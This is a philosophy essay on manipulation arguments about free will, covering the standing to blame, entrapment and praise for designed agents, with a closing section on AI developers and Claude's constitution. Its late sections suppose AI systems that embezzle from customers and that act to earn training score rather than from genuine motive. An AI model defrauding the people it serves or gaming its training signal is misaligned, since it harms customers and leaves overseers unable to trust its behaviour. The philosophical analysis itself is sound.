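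The explanations of why people excuse human beings predict different results for that experiment. Phillips and Shaw's participants excused an agent when they thought someone else had made the agent act, so they might well blame the AI less if its developer wanted the fraud. If the deep self hypothesis is right, the result should depend on whether people believe the system has a better self underneath its training. Someone who thinks there is nothing beneath the training has no such reason to excuse the system, however carefully the developer planned the fraud. If bypassing matters most, as it did for Murray and Lombrozo's participants, whether someone secretly altered a system already at work should affect blame more than whether its first developer had a plan.

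### Are untutored judgements evidence?

Mele doubts that untrained people's judgements are worth much on complicated theoretical questions, and would rather ask his reflective agnostics. The experiments give his doubt some support. About a quarter of the people in Cova's first study failed his checks. In the pilot study, many participants misread the question of whether Bill was "morally responsible for saving" Mrs White as asking whether he had a duty to save her.

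Sripada replies that ordinary people can imagine the stories as philosophers intend, and that many of them did. His participants disagreed about whether Dr. Z had damaged Bill, and those who thought he had not were the most likely to call Bill free. It would be surprising if answers that came only from confusion followed the pattern that leading compatibilists had predicted. Sripada also argues that incompatibilists cannot easily give up intuitions about manipulation, because without those intuitions they would have to rely on general arguments such as the consequence argument, which apply equally to people who were not manipulated.

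Björnsson disagrees with Sripada about what people's answers mean, but also thinks they are worth collecting. Experts disagree about the central cases, and each side may have learned to notice the details that suit its own theory, so the answers of people with no theory to defend can provide a check. Philosophers also usually hope that their conclusions about responsibility will matter outside philosophy, which gives them reason to find out whether they are discussing the same thing as everyone else.

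Cova also sees no reason to think that experts have better access to some hidden truth about responsibility, since the idea comes from attitudes and practices much older than philosophy. He is an expert and has never shared the intuition that Ernie is not responsible. Mele expected reflective agnostics to react differently if Ernie poisoned his aunt for her money than if he gave $200 to a homeless shelter, much as participants in Cova's first study did. Cova infers that the agnostics' reactions probably have the same source as everyone else's. However, Mele was only guessing how agnostics would react, and two groups can give the same answers for different reasons.

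A survey cannot show that Ernie deserves blame, just as it cannot settle one of the famous probability puzzles that most people get wrong. But anyone who doubts the mathematical answer to such a puzzle can play the game it describes a thousand times and count how often each strategy wins, and nobody has a comparable way to check what Ernie deserves. Premise 1 rests mainly on intuition, so it matters a good deal if most people do not have that intuition. An incompatibilist can no longer present Ernie's innocence as common ground and ask the compatibilist to explain it away.

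The same results support compatibilism less than they might seem to, because McKenna's warning against trusting intuitions about such remote cases applies as much to the people who held Diane's killer responsible as to those who excused him.

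## May a designer blame the agent it built to do wrong?

Suppose Diana visits Ernie in prison and tells him he should be ashamed of burning down the warehouse. He has just found out that she made him so that he would burn it down, and he answers, "Who are you to blame me?" Many people would take his side, even if they think he belongs in prison. In 2012 Todd based a new argument for incompatibilism on this reaction. It is awkward for hard-line compatibilists because they only have to accept that Diana in particular may not blame Ernie, not that he is innocent.

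### Standing to blame

Whether a person has standing to blame someone, meaning she is entitled to blame him, is a separate question from whether he deserves blame. Brink and Nelkin (2024) point out that a person can be blameworthy even when it would be inappropriate to blame her, for example because the critic is guilty of the same fault. King (2015), in *Manipulation Arguments and the Moral Standing to Blame*, recalls a television advertisement in which a father angrily asks his son where he learned to take drugs, and the boy shouts that he learned it by watching him. The boy may deserve blame, but his father is poorly placed to blame him.

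Standing also matters in civil law, where courts normally refuse to hear a claim from someone who was not wronged. King thinks moral standing works less strictly. The father succeeds in blaming his son, but he isn't justified in doing so.

Blame here means more than an opinion about what someone deserves. Pamela Hieronymi holds that to blame someone is to judge that he has shown ill will, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories of this kind risk confusing blaming someone with judging him blameworthy. Diana knows Ernie's motives better than anyone, so she is entitled to an opinion about them, but her anger seems out of place.

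In 2006, G. A. Cohen described two ways a person can lose the standing to condemn someone else's act. One is hypocrisy. For example, Shapiro scolds Goldstein for missing an evening at their club, and Goldstein replies that Shapiro missed two the week before. The other is complicity, which Cohen sums up as "You're involved in it yourself". For example, a Nazi officer cannot condemn a soldier for obeying the officer's own order, although everyone else can.

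Philosophers often add that the wrong may be none of the critic's business. In Todd's *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, Ian keeps interrupting his partner, and a friend, Julius, feels it is not his place to say anything. Todd thinks Julius may still be privately indignant, so this limits only what he may say. Keegan, who treats his own partner the same way, isn't entitled even to private indignation.

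The obvious objection to Diana blaming Ernie is that she is complicit in the fire. She is not a hypocrite in the way that Shapiro is, because she has never set fire to anything. Ernie also can't tell her that the fire is none of her business, because she arranged it.

### Todd's argument

Todd's *Manipulation and Moral Standing* (2012) argues that complicity cannot explain what is wrong with her blame. Applied to Diana, the argument runs as follows:

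1. Diana may not blame Ernie for the fire, even though he meets every compatibilist condition for responsibility.
2. If Ernie deserved blame, something about Diana would have to explain why she may not blame him.
3. The usual explanations fail, because Diana could sincerely condemn arson and have a good enough reason for making him.
4. So the best explanation is that Ernie does not deserve blame, because his actions were determined.

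Todd replaces Diana with God so that nobody can trace the problem to a wicked designer. King doubts that one case could settle such a large question, even if the argument worked, because the theory that best explains one thing may explain others badly.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Todd goes through the complaints that Cohen groups under complicity. "You forced me to do it" works because it shows the speaker was not responsible. "You asked me to do it" and "You gave me the means" don't show that, and Todd thinks they succeed only if they reveal something bad about the critic.

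Todd supports this with an example of two Nazi commanders in a death camp. Each hears rumours of an escape and orders a soldier, Thomas, to check the fence and raise the alarm if he sees anyone. Thomas sees prisoners escaping and raises the alarm, and the guards catch and kill them. One commander, Steffen, is a committed Nazi, and it would be absurd for him to blame Thomas. The other, Jonas, secretly opposes the regime. To protect his cover, he had to send someone, and he chose Thomas as the man he thought most likely to show mercy. Todd thinks that Jonas may blame Thomas, although both commanders gave the same order. He concludes that involvement in an act removes a critic's standing to blame only when it shows that the critic is not committed to the values that condemn the act. A designer who hated arson would be committed to those values.

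### Is the problem with Ernie or with Diana?

King replies that Todd's explanation is too broad. If Ernie does not deserve blame, then anyone's blame is inappropriate, yet Diana's seems inappropriate in a way that the competitor's does not. The explanation for this difference should involve something particular to Diana, and she is the one who planned the fire.

King also argues that someone can lose the standing to blame through involvement that wasn't itself wrong. In King's example, Charlie knows that Linus is trying to lose weight and has trouble resisting sweets. Charlie takes him to dinner next door to an ice cream shop, perhaps because he thinks Linus should learn to face temptation, and Linus gives in. Linus's family may reproach him for breaking his promise to them, but it would be galling if Charlie did. King adds that Linus can agree he has as much free will as any libertarian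 could want and still find Charlie's blame unfair.

We can test the two explanations by removing determinism. If Diana's blame is out of place because Ernie was determined, it should then become acceptable. In *Theological Determinism and God's Standing to Blame*, Capes describes a case without determinism. Gangsters have kidnapped Jen's children and will harm them unless she gets somebody to hit her in anger, without telling him why. Jen is a psychologist, and she knows that her patient George is painfully sensitive about his looks. She insults his looks until he slaps her, and the gangsters release the children. George is normally gentle, he could have kept his temper, and he knew that he should, so he deserves at least a little blame. But Jen would be behaving very badly if she then reported him to the police for assault.

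Capes is an incompatibilist, so he isn't trying to defend compatibilism. He argues that blaming George expresses opposition to what he did, and Jen cannot honestly express that because she wanted him to do it and did all she could to make it happen. In *Resisting Todd's moral-standing zygote argument* (2018), McKenna similarly traces the manipulator's loss of standing to her intention to cause the wrongdoing.

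Todd answers the charge of bad faith by arguing that a designer can include a lie in her plan and still condemn lying. Other things being equal, she would prefer a world without that lie, and she accepts it only because the plan as a whole is so good. Capes agrees that the designer's general opposition to lying can be sincere, as Jen's opposition to violence is. But Jen did not oppose this particular slap, which is what she would be blaming George for. Capes also changes Todd's story so that Jonas needs the prisoners caught to keep his cover. Jonas picks Mark, the soldier least likely to show mercy, and threatens to have him shot if he disobeys. Jonas hates the regime as much as he did in Todd's version, but he can hardly reproach Mark for raising the alarm.

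I think Capes is right about this, and his point is enough to defeat step 3. Mele's Diana wants the fire, so she is far more like the Jonas who picks Mark than the one who hopes for mercy.

King also poses a dilemma. If Diana did wrong in making Ernie, her own wrongdoing may explain why she can't blame him. If she did nothing wrong, that must be because the fire was necessary for some greater good, and then she cannot wish that he had gone home. King compares her to Seth, who watches Cain take aim at a man whom Cain mistakes for his enemy Abel. Seth knows that the man is really a terrorist about to set off a bomb that would kill millions. Cain shoots him for purely selfish reasons. Seth can blame Cain for wanting Abel dead, but he can hardly blame him for a shot he hoped Cain would take. Diana is in an even weaker position to blame Ernie, because she also chose his motives.

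### Who may blame Ernie?

Todd could still say that everyone's blame is inappropriate and that Diana's is only the most obvious example. The table lists the people who might blame Ernie and compares the possible answers for each. The second column gives Todd's own conclusion, the third gives King's reply on behalf of the compatibilist, and the last gives the view that Todd thinks a consistent compatibilist should hold.

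| Who blames Ernie | If he does not deserve blame | If he deserves it but Diana has lost her standing | If he deserves it and Diana sincerely condemns arson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diana | Out of place | Out of place | Acceptable |
| The competitor | Out of place | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| A passer-by | Out of place | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Ernie himself | Out of place | Acceptable | Acceptable |

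The competitor who lost his warehouse will probably be furious with Diana as well as Ernie when he hears about her. On Todd's conclusion, he can still demand compensation, but he is mistaken to resent Ernie. On King's view, he can rightly resent both, and neither can avoid blame by blaming the other.

The passer-by has less at stake. She might have no business commenting if Ernie had only been rude to his brother, but arson endangers the whole street. Cova's participants were in her position, and most of them held the designed killer responsible. This fits King's view better than Todd's conclusion, but Cova did not ask them whether the goddess could blame him, so the study doesn't compare a designer's blame with a bystander's.

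Ernie's own case is a useful test of what complicity is, because nobody is more involved in the fire than he is. If involvement alone removed standing, no wrongdoer could properly blame himself. Capes's explanation avoids this result, because a remorseful Ernie now sincerely opposes what he did. It also suggests that Diana could recover some standing. Todd allows that Steffen might criticise Thomas after the war if he were prepared to condemn himself too. Similarly, Diana might come to regret the whole scheme and tell Ernie that they had both done something terrible. That would be much easier to accept than the lecture in the prison, but she could not say it if she would still make him again.

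Of the three views, King's fits these reactions best, and it is consistent with compatibilism. But it doesn't show that Ernie deserves blame, because an incompatibilist can accept everything King says about Diana and add that Ernie is blameless for other reasons. Todd's argument fails because people's reaction to Diana blaming Ernie supports neither compatibilism nor incompatibilism.

### Could God blame us?

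In his later paper on God's standing, Todd separates this question from the problem of evil. A morally perfect creator might be too closely involved in people's sins to blame them for sinning. A creator might also be entitled to blame people despite having made serious mistakes, as imperfect human beings often are.

Todd first considers the God of the open theists, who gives people free will without knowing how they will use it. Pereboom had objected that such a God could at least have given everyone a better start. He cited a New Zealand study of boys with a weak version of a gene that affects aggression. Among those who had also been abused, 85 per cent turned to criminal or antisocial behaviour. Todd answers that God would take this into account and blame them only as much as they deserved. He adds that people don't lose the standing to blame simply because they failed to prevent a wrong.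 For example, if a terrorist threatens to kill twenty people unless Nigel kills five, and Nigel refuses, Nigel may certainly blame the terrorist for killing the twenty.

Todd argues that if compatibilism is true, a God who determines everything has standing to blame, since he can condemn the sins that he includes in his plan. Todd expects many readers to find that absurd, and tells them to give up compatibilism. Russell, a compatibilist, had tried to avoid this choice by saying that there is "insufficient causal distance" between a controller and the person he controls. Todd finds this baffling, because he thinks that if God has really made people free and responsible, no further distance should be needed.

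Russell's phrase is unhelpful because distance is not the problem. Jen could not blame George even though she did not control him completely and he was free by anyone's standards. John Ross Churchill suggests another way for God to keep his standing to blame. Blame often includes a shocked question, such as "How could you do such a thing?", which a God who determined the act can't sincerely ask. But Churchill points out that people can blame without asking anything, as Hamlet blames Claudius. Capes replies that God would still be insincere, since he would be condemning an act that he meant to happen.

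### Entrapment

The law has a similar problem when the police bring about the crime they then want to punish. In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), a government informer met Joseph Sherman at a doctor's office where both were apparently receiving treatment for drug addiction. The informer said the treatment wasn't working and asked Sherman several times to find him drugs. Sherman put him off at first but then gave in, and the government prosecuted Sherman. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction.

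In entrapment cases, American federal courts ask whether government agents induced the crime and whether the defendant was already disposed to commit it. In England, since a House of Lords decision in 2001, entrapment has been no defence to the charge, but a judge may halt the prosecution as an abuse of the court's process. The English rule is the closer parallel to lost standing, because it can bar the state from trying a defendant even if he is guilty.

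Private entrapment fits the parallel too. American federal law gives no entrapment defence to someone talked into a crime by a neighbour rather than a police officer. The pressure may have been exactly the same, so the legal difference cannot lie in how blameworthy the person is. The difference makes sense if the defence exists partly to restrain the state. Similarly, if Diana is a private goddess, Ernie has no complaint against the court. If she works for the police, the court should probably refuse to try him, but the competitor is still free to resent him.

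The American test of disposition is hard to apply to Ernie, because he did not exist before Diana got involved. Capes makes a similar point about one of Todd's examples. Bob knows that Fred keeps burgling his house, so he invites Fred over, leaves something valuable in view and films him taking it. Todd thinks Bob may blame Fred for this theft, although Bob set it up. Capes suspects we agree because of the earlier burglaries, in which Bob had no part. If Fred had never stolen before and Bob tempted him for some other purpose, Bob's indignation would be much harder to defend.

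The parallel has limits. Judges may halt a case to discourage police misconduct, whatever they think about standing. Philosophers also discuss a broader version of the problem, in which the state is partly responsible for the conditions that lead people into crime. It is much harder to say when that responsibility should stop the state from punishing them.

### Two AI developers

Suppose that an AI system can deserve blame, and that a developer trains one to embezzle from its customers. When the fraud is discovered, she says she is appalled by what the system did. She is in Diana's position, and her statement is worse than tactless because it distracts people from the fact that she wanted the money. The customers can blame both her and the system.

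A second developer trains her system to be honest, tests it carefully and releases it, and it embezzles anyway. She caused the fraud in the sense that she created the system that committed it. But she opposed it throughout, and nothing she did should stop her from blaming the system. Capes gives a similar example of a parent who makes his children attend a family gathering, knowing that they will probably sulk. The parent may tell them off for sulking, because he never intended it.

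Real developers may often fall between these two. A developer's tests might show that her system will cheat about one customer in a thousand. She could fix this with another month of work, but she releases it now to beat a competitor. She doesn't want the cheating and gains nothing from it, so on Capes's account she can oppose it in good faith. But King's Charlie didn't want Linus to fail either, and his knowledge seemed enough to take away his standing to blame. The developer also differs from Capes's parent, who had little say in how his children behaved. I think she can disapprove of the cheating, but she has no right to be outraged by it, because she thought preventing it was less important than avoiding a month's delay.

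It is hard to see how Ernie could deserve different treatment just because Diana foresaw the fire without intending it. But a developer's intentions could change whether she is entitled to blame the agent she built, and this is much easier to see. It may partly explain the feeling that Diana's plan must matter.

A developer might also set a trap for a system, such as giving it access to a fake bank account to see whether it steals. If she hopes it will pass, she resembles the Jonas who sent Thomas to the fence, and she can blame the system if it fails. If she keeps adjusting the temptation until the system gives in, because she needs a striking example for a talk, she is closer to Jen.

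### Correcting without blaming

A developer who has lost her standing to blame the system can still retrain it. Blame can be a means of correction, and Brink and Nelkin mention that it reinforces moral norms in moral education. But correction often works without blame. People regularly correct dogs and small children without thinking that they deserve blame.

A designer can retrain the agent to make the fraud less likely without blaming anyone for it. Engineers sometimes call a low score in training a penalty, but it need not express condemnation. According to Capes, ordinary punishment does express condemnation, which is why he thinks someone who wanted the crime cannot punish it in good faith.

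Correction therefore doesn't depend on whether the system deserves blame or whether the developer is entitled to blame it. The developer who trained her system to embezzle has more reason than anyone to retrain it, because she caused the fault. Likewise, a father who taught his son to steal has no right to be indignant when the police bring the boy home, but he ought to teach him to stop.

Correction can be wrong for other reasons. If Diana secretly replaced Ernie's values with kinder ones while he was in prison, she would be treating him as the psychologists treated Sally, even though he would become a better man. She would need his consent or a very strong justification, and the fact that he deserved blame would not be enough. Whether a developer needs anything similar before retraining an AI system depends on whether the system has interests or settled values of its own that retraining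 could violate.

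## Do agents designed to be good deserve praise?

Suppose Diana wants to save a life instead of burning a warehouse. She assembles a zygote that will grow into a different Ernie. At thirty, he sees a child struggling in a river, decides that he must help, and dives in. He is as sane and self-controlled as the Ernie who burns the warehouse, and Diana planned his life just as carefully. The child's parents thank him. If they knew about Diana, should they thank only her?

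Several of the reasons for excusing the arsonist would also take away the rescuer's credit. Ernie controls neither the past nor the laws of nature, whether he is diving to rescue someone or striking a match. Waller's principle reduces praise as well as blame. Deery and Nahmias would call Diana the causal source of the rescue, provided she would have adjusted the cell to ensure it. Yet although Cova's participants held a designed killer less responsible than an ordinary one, they held a designed benefactor about as responsible as an ordinary one. They may have been generous, or good acts may require less freedom than bad ones.

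### Wolf's asymmetry

Susan Wolf thinks that agents designed to be good do deserve praise. In *Asymmetrical freedom*, Wolf (1980) argues that someone who does the right thing for the right reasons is free and responsible even if determinism is true, while someone who does wrong is responsible only if she could have done otherwise. In *Deep Responsibility and "Morality"*, Russell (2024) traces this asymmetry to a single requirement in Wolf's later book *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), that a responsible person must be able to see what she ought to do and to do it for that reason. Someone who does so has shown that she has this ability, but a wrongdoer has not, so we need to ask whether he could have done better.

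Wolf's example of someone who deserves praise is a woman who sees a boy drowning and jumps in without stopping to think. She understands the situation so well, and cares so much, that she could not have stayed on the beach. Wolf sees no reason to think the woman would deserve more credit if she had also been able to let him drown. Wolf contrasts her with JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator, who grew up sharing his father's values and is now just as cruel. JoJo acts on values he fully accepts, but his upbringing has left him unable to see what is wrong with them, so Wolf concludes that he does not deserve blame.

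On this view the designed rescuer deserves full credit, because he is in the same position as the swimmer. Whether Ernie, the arsonist, deserves blame depends on how Diana made the fire inevitable. Wolf distinguishes psychological determinism, on which a person's history and the laws of psychology leave her only one choice, from physical determinism. Rose, a professor, watches television when she ought to be grading papers. The laws of physics ensure this, but nothing in her psychology does, and Wolf thinks she deserves blame. Ernie is like JoJo if his character allowed him no choice except arson, but like Rose if his character left the choice open and only the physical details determined it.

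Wolf can therefore accept Mele's no-difference premise and still reject the claim that Ernie is responsible for nothing he does. On her view, if Ernie does even one good deed for the right reasons, he deserves praise for it, and so would Bernie.

Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, agree with Wolf about the swimmer but reject the asymmetry. In their case, which is like Frankfurt's, Joe pushes a child off a pier as he had planned. If he had wavered, a device that Max secretly put in his brain would have forced him to do it. Like Jones, Joe could not have done otherwise, yet he is plainly to blame. Wolf might answer that Joe's own psychology left him a choice, so Fischer and Ravizza offer a second version, in which Max implants an irresistible desire to push the child that would take effect only if Joe began to hesitate. Joe still acts on his original plan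 and still seems blameworthy.

They think Wolf drew her conclusion from too few cases. JoJo's upbringing caused his cruelty, whereas Max's device had no effect. JoJo's excuse may be the way he came to act rather than his lack of an alternative.

Fischer and Ravizza suggest a weaker asymmetry that might be true. Some people deserve praise for a good act even though something that helped cause it made it inevitable, but nobody deserves blame for a bad act that came about in that way. This version suits Ernie better than the original because Diana's design, unlike Max's device, actually led to his act. But if determinism makes every act inevitable, as the consequence argument implies, this version has the awkward consequence that people in a deterministic world can deserve praise but never blame. The cashier who robs the till would deserve no blame for it, but he would deserve thanks if he returned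 a lost purse.

The asymmetry has had few supporters. In 2013 Gary Watson wrote that he knew of only two, Wolf and Dana Nelkin. Mayr (2019) has since defended a restricted form of it in *Alternative possibilities and asymmetry*, arguing that responsibility for praiseworthy acts cannot generally presuppose that the agent could have acted otherwise.

An older objection applies to the half of Wolf's view that Fischer and Ravizza accept. An ancient author said of the Roman statesman Cato that he was good because he could not be otherwise. Thomas Reid replied in 1788 that, taken literally, this praises only Cato's constitution, meaning his natural make-up, "which was no more the work of Cato, than his existence". Reid would say the same of Ernie, whose make-up was Diana's work. But the swimmer did not make herself either, so anyone who wants to praise her and not Ernie needs some further difference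 between them. On Reid's view, she deserves praise only if she could have left the boy to drown.

Russell thinks Wolf's requirement for blame rests on a concern for fairness, since it seems unfair to blame people who had no opportunity to do better. That would explain why praise seems to require less, because undeserved praise seldom harms the person who receives it, but it doesn't show that the praise is deserved. A town might have one medal to give and two rescuers who each pulled a child from the river, Ernie and a woman nobody designed. If Ernie gets the medal without having earned it, she has a fair complaint.

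### Acting for the reasons that make an act right

Fischer and Ravizza add a case in which a woman called Maxine secretly controls Martha's brain with a device and makes her save a drowning child. The rescue is a good act, and it was inevitable, but Martha does not deserve praise for it. If Ernie deserves praise, it must be because he has something that Martha lacks in this case.

Nomy Arpaly's *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) offers one possible account of when agents deserve praise. As Semler explains in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), Arpaly asks why people who do the same thing can deserve different degrees of praise. Suppose two swimmers each save a child, one because the child will otherwise die and the other because a television crew is filming. Both do the right thing, but only the first is moved by what makes it right. On Arpaly's account, she therefore deserves praise,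 and she deserves more of it the more deeply she cares. One sign of how much she cares is what would have stopped her. A swimmer who would have dived into freezing water cares more than one who would have left the rescue to someone else to avoid ruining her clothes.

People can meet this standard without having the right moral theory. Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing this is wrong. Huck has come to see that Jim is a person like himself, which is a good reason to help him, whatever Huck was taught about slaves and property. Arpaly gives Huck credit for responding to that reason.

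When we apply the account to Ernie, the fact that a child was drowning both made the rescue right and moved him to attempt it. Diana is not part of either explanation, and Ernie and Bernie would brave the same cold water. So if the account is correct, where a person's concern came from does not affect how much praise an act deserves. The controlled Martha deserves no praise because Maxine's device would have sent her into the water whether or not she cared about the child.

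The account is harder to accept when someone's values change overnight. Suppose that the psychologists who gave Sally a killer's values give Chuck, the killer, the values she used to have. He wakes up horrified by his past and saves a neighbour from a fire that afternoon. By Arpaly's standard, he deserves as much praise as Sally would have deserved for the same rescue before her values changed. Some people will agree, and others will think the psychologists deserve the credit. But anyone who gives Chuck full credit for his new kindness needs a reason not to blame Sally fully for cruelty she acquired in the same way.

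A sceptic about responsibility can accept everything Arpaly says about motives, and agree that the rescue was admirable and showed a good heart, yet still deny that Ernie deserves anything for it. Watson draws a similar distinction between judging the character that an act expresses and holding the person to account for it. The distinction matters a great deal for blame, because holding people to account can mean punishing them, but it matters less for praise. Once the parents have thanked Ernie and called him brave and kind, it is not obvious what credit, other than the medal, the sceptic is refusing him.

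### Rules from outside and ideas from outside

Two other arguments would deny a designed agent credit however good its motives were. Hew's *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015) asks where an agent's rules come from. Take any system and list whoever or whatever supplied its rules, then whoever supplied those suppliers with theirs, and so on. If every such chain reaches a human being outside the system after a finite number of steps, the system is not a moral agent, and the humans at the ends of the chains have all the responsibility. A mousetrap fails at the first step because people gave it its one rule. (Hew uses "praise" to cover blame as well.)

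Hew argues that learning does not make a machine deserve praise. A learning program changes its own rules, but the part that makes the changes stays as its programmer wrote it. He says the same about programs that evolve, because people specify how the population grows and which candidates survive. Suppose machines build other machines for a thousand generations, and the last one builds a mousetrap. It is still only a mousetrap, and the people who started the process are no less responsible for it.

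A machine could escape only if its rules and the mechanism that supplies them rewrote each other until nothing of the human original remained. Hew thinks neural networks might make this possible, but not if human training determines their weights. Hakli and Mäkelä object to goals that a robot cannot shed, but Hew would object even to a goal that it could shed, if people had supplied both the goal and the means of replacing it.

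Read literally, the test does not exclude Ernie, because Diana is a goddess and not a human being. His credit can hardly depend on that, so suppose the test covers any outside designer. Diana could then plan for Ernie to rewrite every value she gave him, by a method that he would also rewrite. He would pass the test even though she had arranged the whole process. This does not refute the test, since Hew offers it only as a way to rule agents out, but an agent can replace everything a designer gave him and still not be free of the designer.

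Barnes's argument that Ernie lacks creativity concerns ideas rather than rules. As De Marco and Cyr report his definition, someone communicates an action to another person when she grasps the idea of it, intends him to grasp it, and does something that transmits it to him. Leaving hints does not count, nor does pointing out a sign that somebody else put up. Diana thought of the rescue thirty years before Ernie did, so on Barnes's view he is carrying out her idea, much as an actor speaks an author's lines.

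But Barnes requires creativity in only one nearby possible situation, and De Marco and Cyr point out that Ernie may meet this requirement. Nearby situations are supposed to include ones that differ in ways that could affect whether he performs the act, such as one in which Diana never designs him. In that situation nobody has communicated the idea to him, so he acts creatively. Barnes would need some reason to exclude it.

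Originality matters less to moral credit than to the credit we give poets and inventors. The thousandth person to pull a child from a river deserves as much praise as the first, and a man who dives in because a bystander shouts "Save her!" has still risked his life.

### A well-brought-up child

Both tests should give sensible results for ordinary upbringing. Suppose a twelve-year-old girl's parents have taught her, patiently and by example, to help people in trouble. When she sees a small boy fall through the ice on a pond, she lies flat and pushes a branch out to him. Almost everyone would praise her, and most people would also compliment her parents.

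The girl's parents supplied many of her rules. Hew's reply to a similar worry about adults is that a woman in her right mind helps supply her own rules, so credit for what she does need not be traced past her. It is unclear at what age this becomes true, or why it could not become true of a machine that examined and revised its own rules. Hew could better reply that no human being designed the girl's capacity to learn. But suppose doctors had designed it by editing her genes before birth, and it worked exactly like other children's. Hew would then have to trace both her rules and her means of acquiring them to other people, and give those people all the credit for what she did on the ice, which seems plainly wrong.

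Barnes's test does better. The girl's parents told her to help people but never mentioned branches, so the plan was her own. Even if she had learned it at school, she could have thought of something new on another day, and that is all Barnes requires. His view becomes less attractive if her parents foresaw every emergency she might ever face and taught her what to do in each. She might then have nothing original left to do, but she would be no less brave for going out on the ice.

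### Augustine on merit and gifts

Christian theologians had to reconcile praise with design long before the Zygote Argument. Augustine wrote in a letter of about 418 to the future Pope Sixtus III that when God crowns our merits, he crowns nothing but his own gifts. He was opposing followers of Pelagius, who thought that people could live well by their own power and so earn God's favour. Augustine accepted that the saints have merits and that heaven rewards them, but he held that God gave them the good will from which those merits came. In 1547 the Council of Trent kept both claims, teaching that God is so generous that he wants his own gifts to be people's merits.

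A God who rewards his own gifts is more like a teacher who gives a prize to a pupil she taught to read than a sculptor who gives a prize to her own statue. The statue has done nothing, whereas the saint has fed the hungry. The pupil's prize is not a sham, because he did the reading. He would be foolish only to boast that he had needed no help, and boasting was what Augustine most wanted to rule out.

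Augustine's view is also asymmetrical, but it differs from Wolf's. Wolf excuses JoJo because he could not do better, whereas Augustine thought fallen people were guilty even though they could not do good without God's help. He therefore regarded good acts as God's gifts and sins as entirely people's own. If Diana made one Ernie for the rescue and another for the fire, she could not likewise take credit for the first and disown the second, because she worked equally hard on both.

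### Dividing the credit

The parents on the riverbank can thank Diana without thanking Ernie any less. Tierney and Glick denied that shares of blame must add up to one, and De Marco and Cyr cite further arguments by Alex Kaiserman and Carolina Sartorio against the idea. Mele's case of the mad Diana lets us test the same idea for praise. Suppose that the sane Diana deserves nine-tenths of the credit for the rescue and Ernie deserves one-tenth. If Diana is instead mad and not responsible for anything, and the shares must still add up to one, Ernie must deserve all the credit, although he makes the same dive for the same reasons. It is much easier to believe that he deserves full credit in both cases.

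Praise for a good motive does not have to be divided among people, as prize money or the work of carrying a piano does, because one person's concern for the child does not reduce anyone else's. Diana and Ernie also did different things. She made a man who would save a child, and he saved the child. If she made him only because the child would grow up to be a useful servant, then according to Arpaly's account she deserves no praise, and the praise Ernie deserves is unaffected.

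Diana can also praise Ernie more easily than she could blame him. She could not honestly condemn a fire that she had wanted, but she can sincerely applaud the rescue because she wanted it, though her praise may sound a little self-congratulatory.

### What praise for Claude would require

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues 2026), a new constitution that Anthropic published on 21 January 2026, describes "Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior" and states that its content directly shapes that behaviour. The quoted phrase attributes the values to Claude and the intentions behind them to Anthropic. Augustine would have found no contradiction in that, since a gift belongs to the person who receives it. But the phrase doesn't settle whether the values are Claude's own in a sense that would earn it credit, because people also speak of a thermostat's settings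 without thinking the thermostat deserves credit for them.

Claude also could not settle the matter just by saying it agreed with the document. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses the constitution's principles during training to criticise and revise its own answers. The same training may therefore have produced both its values and its approval of them. The well-brought-up girl is in a similar position, because her parents taught her to be kind and to think well of kindness. Her approval means more if she can also find fault with some of what they taught her and say why.

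Claude would get no credit under Hew's test. The constitution lists several Claude models among its contributors, so the chain of suppliers passes through earlier AI systems, but it still ends with the people who trained them. Barnes's argument fits Claude better than Ernie in one respect, because the constitution is a text addressed to Claude rather than an arrangement of atoms in a cell. However, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that models need to understand why the company wants certain behaviour, so they can apply broad principles in new situations instead of mechanically following specific rules. A system that did this well would sometimes do good things that nobody at Anthropic had thought of, and Barnes could count the ideas behind them as the system's own.

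On Arpaly's account, whether an AI system deserves praise depends on its motive. Suppose a customer asks an AI model how to restart a gas heater, and the model warns him that the fault he describes could fill the room with carbon monoxide. It deserves praise only if it warns him because he might die. If it does so because such warnings scored well in training, it is like the swimmer who dived for the cameras. Researchers could look for cases where the two motives lead to different answers, such as a danger the training never covered or a situation where a warning would probably lower the score. A good score on a single test would not establish the motive, as Anthropic's experiments on older Claude models showed.

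Semler sets out conditions that a system would have to meet to act for moral reasons at all, before any question about its motives arises. It would have to be capable of intentional action, which on the standard view requires states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. It would also need moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. Using moral words correctly may not be enough to show that it has the concepts. It should at least be able to tell a moral rule from a convention, as most people can tell that hitting a guest is morally wrong, while serving him soup with a fork only breaks a convention.

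Semler argues that a system could have all four capacities without being conscious. In her example, Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and her wanting it need not feel like anything. If Semler is right, a system could deserve praise for warning the customer about his heater even if it felt no concern for him, as long as it warned him because his life was in danger.
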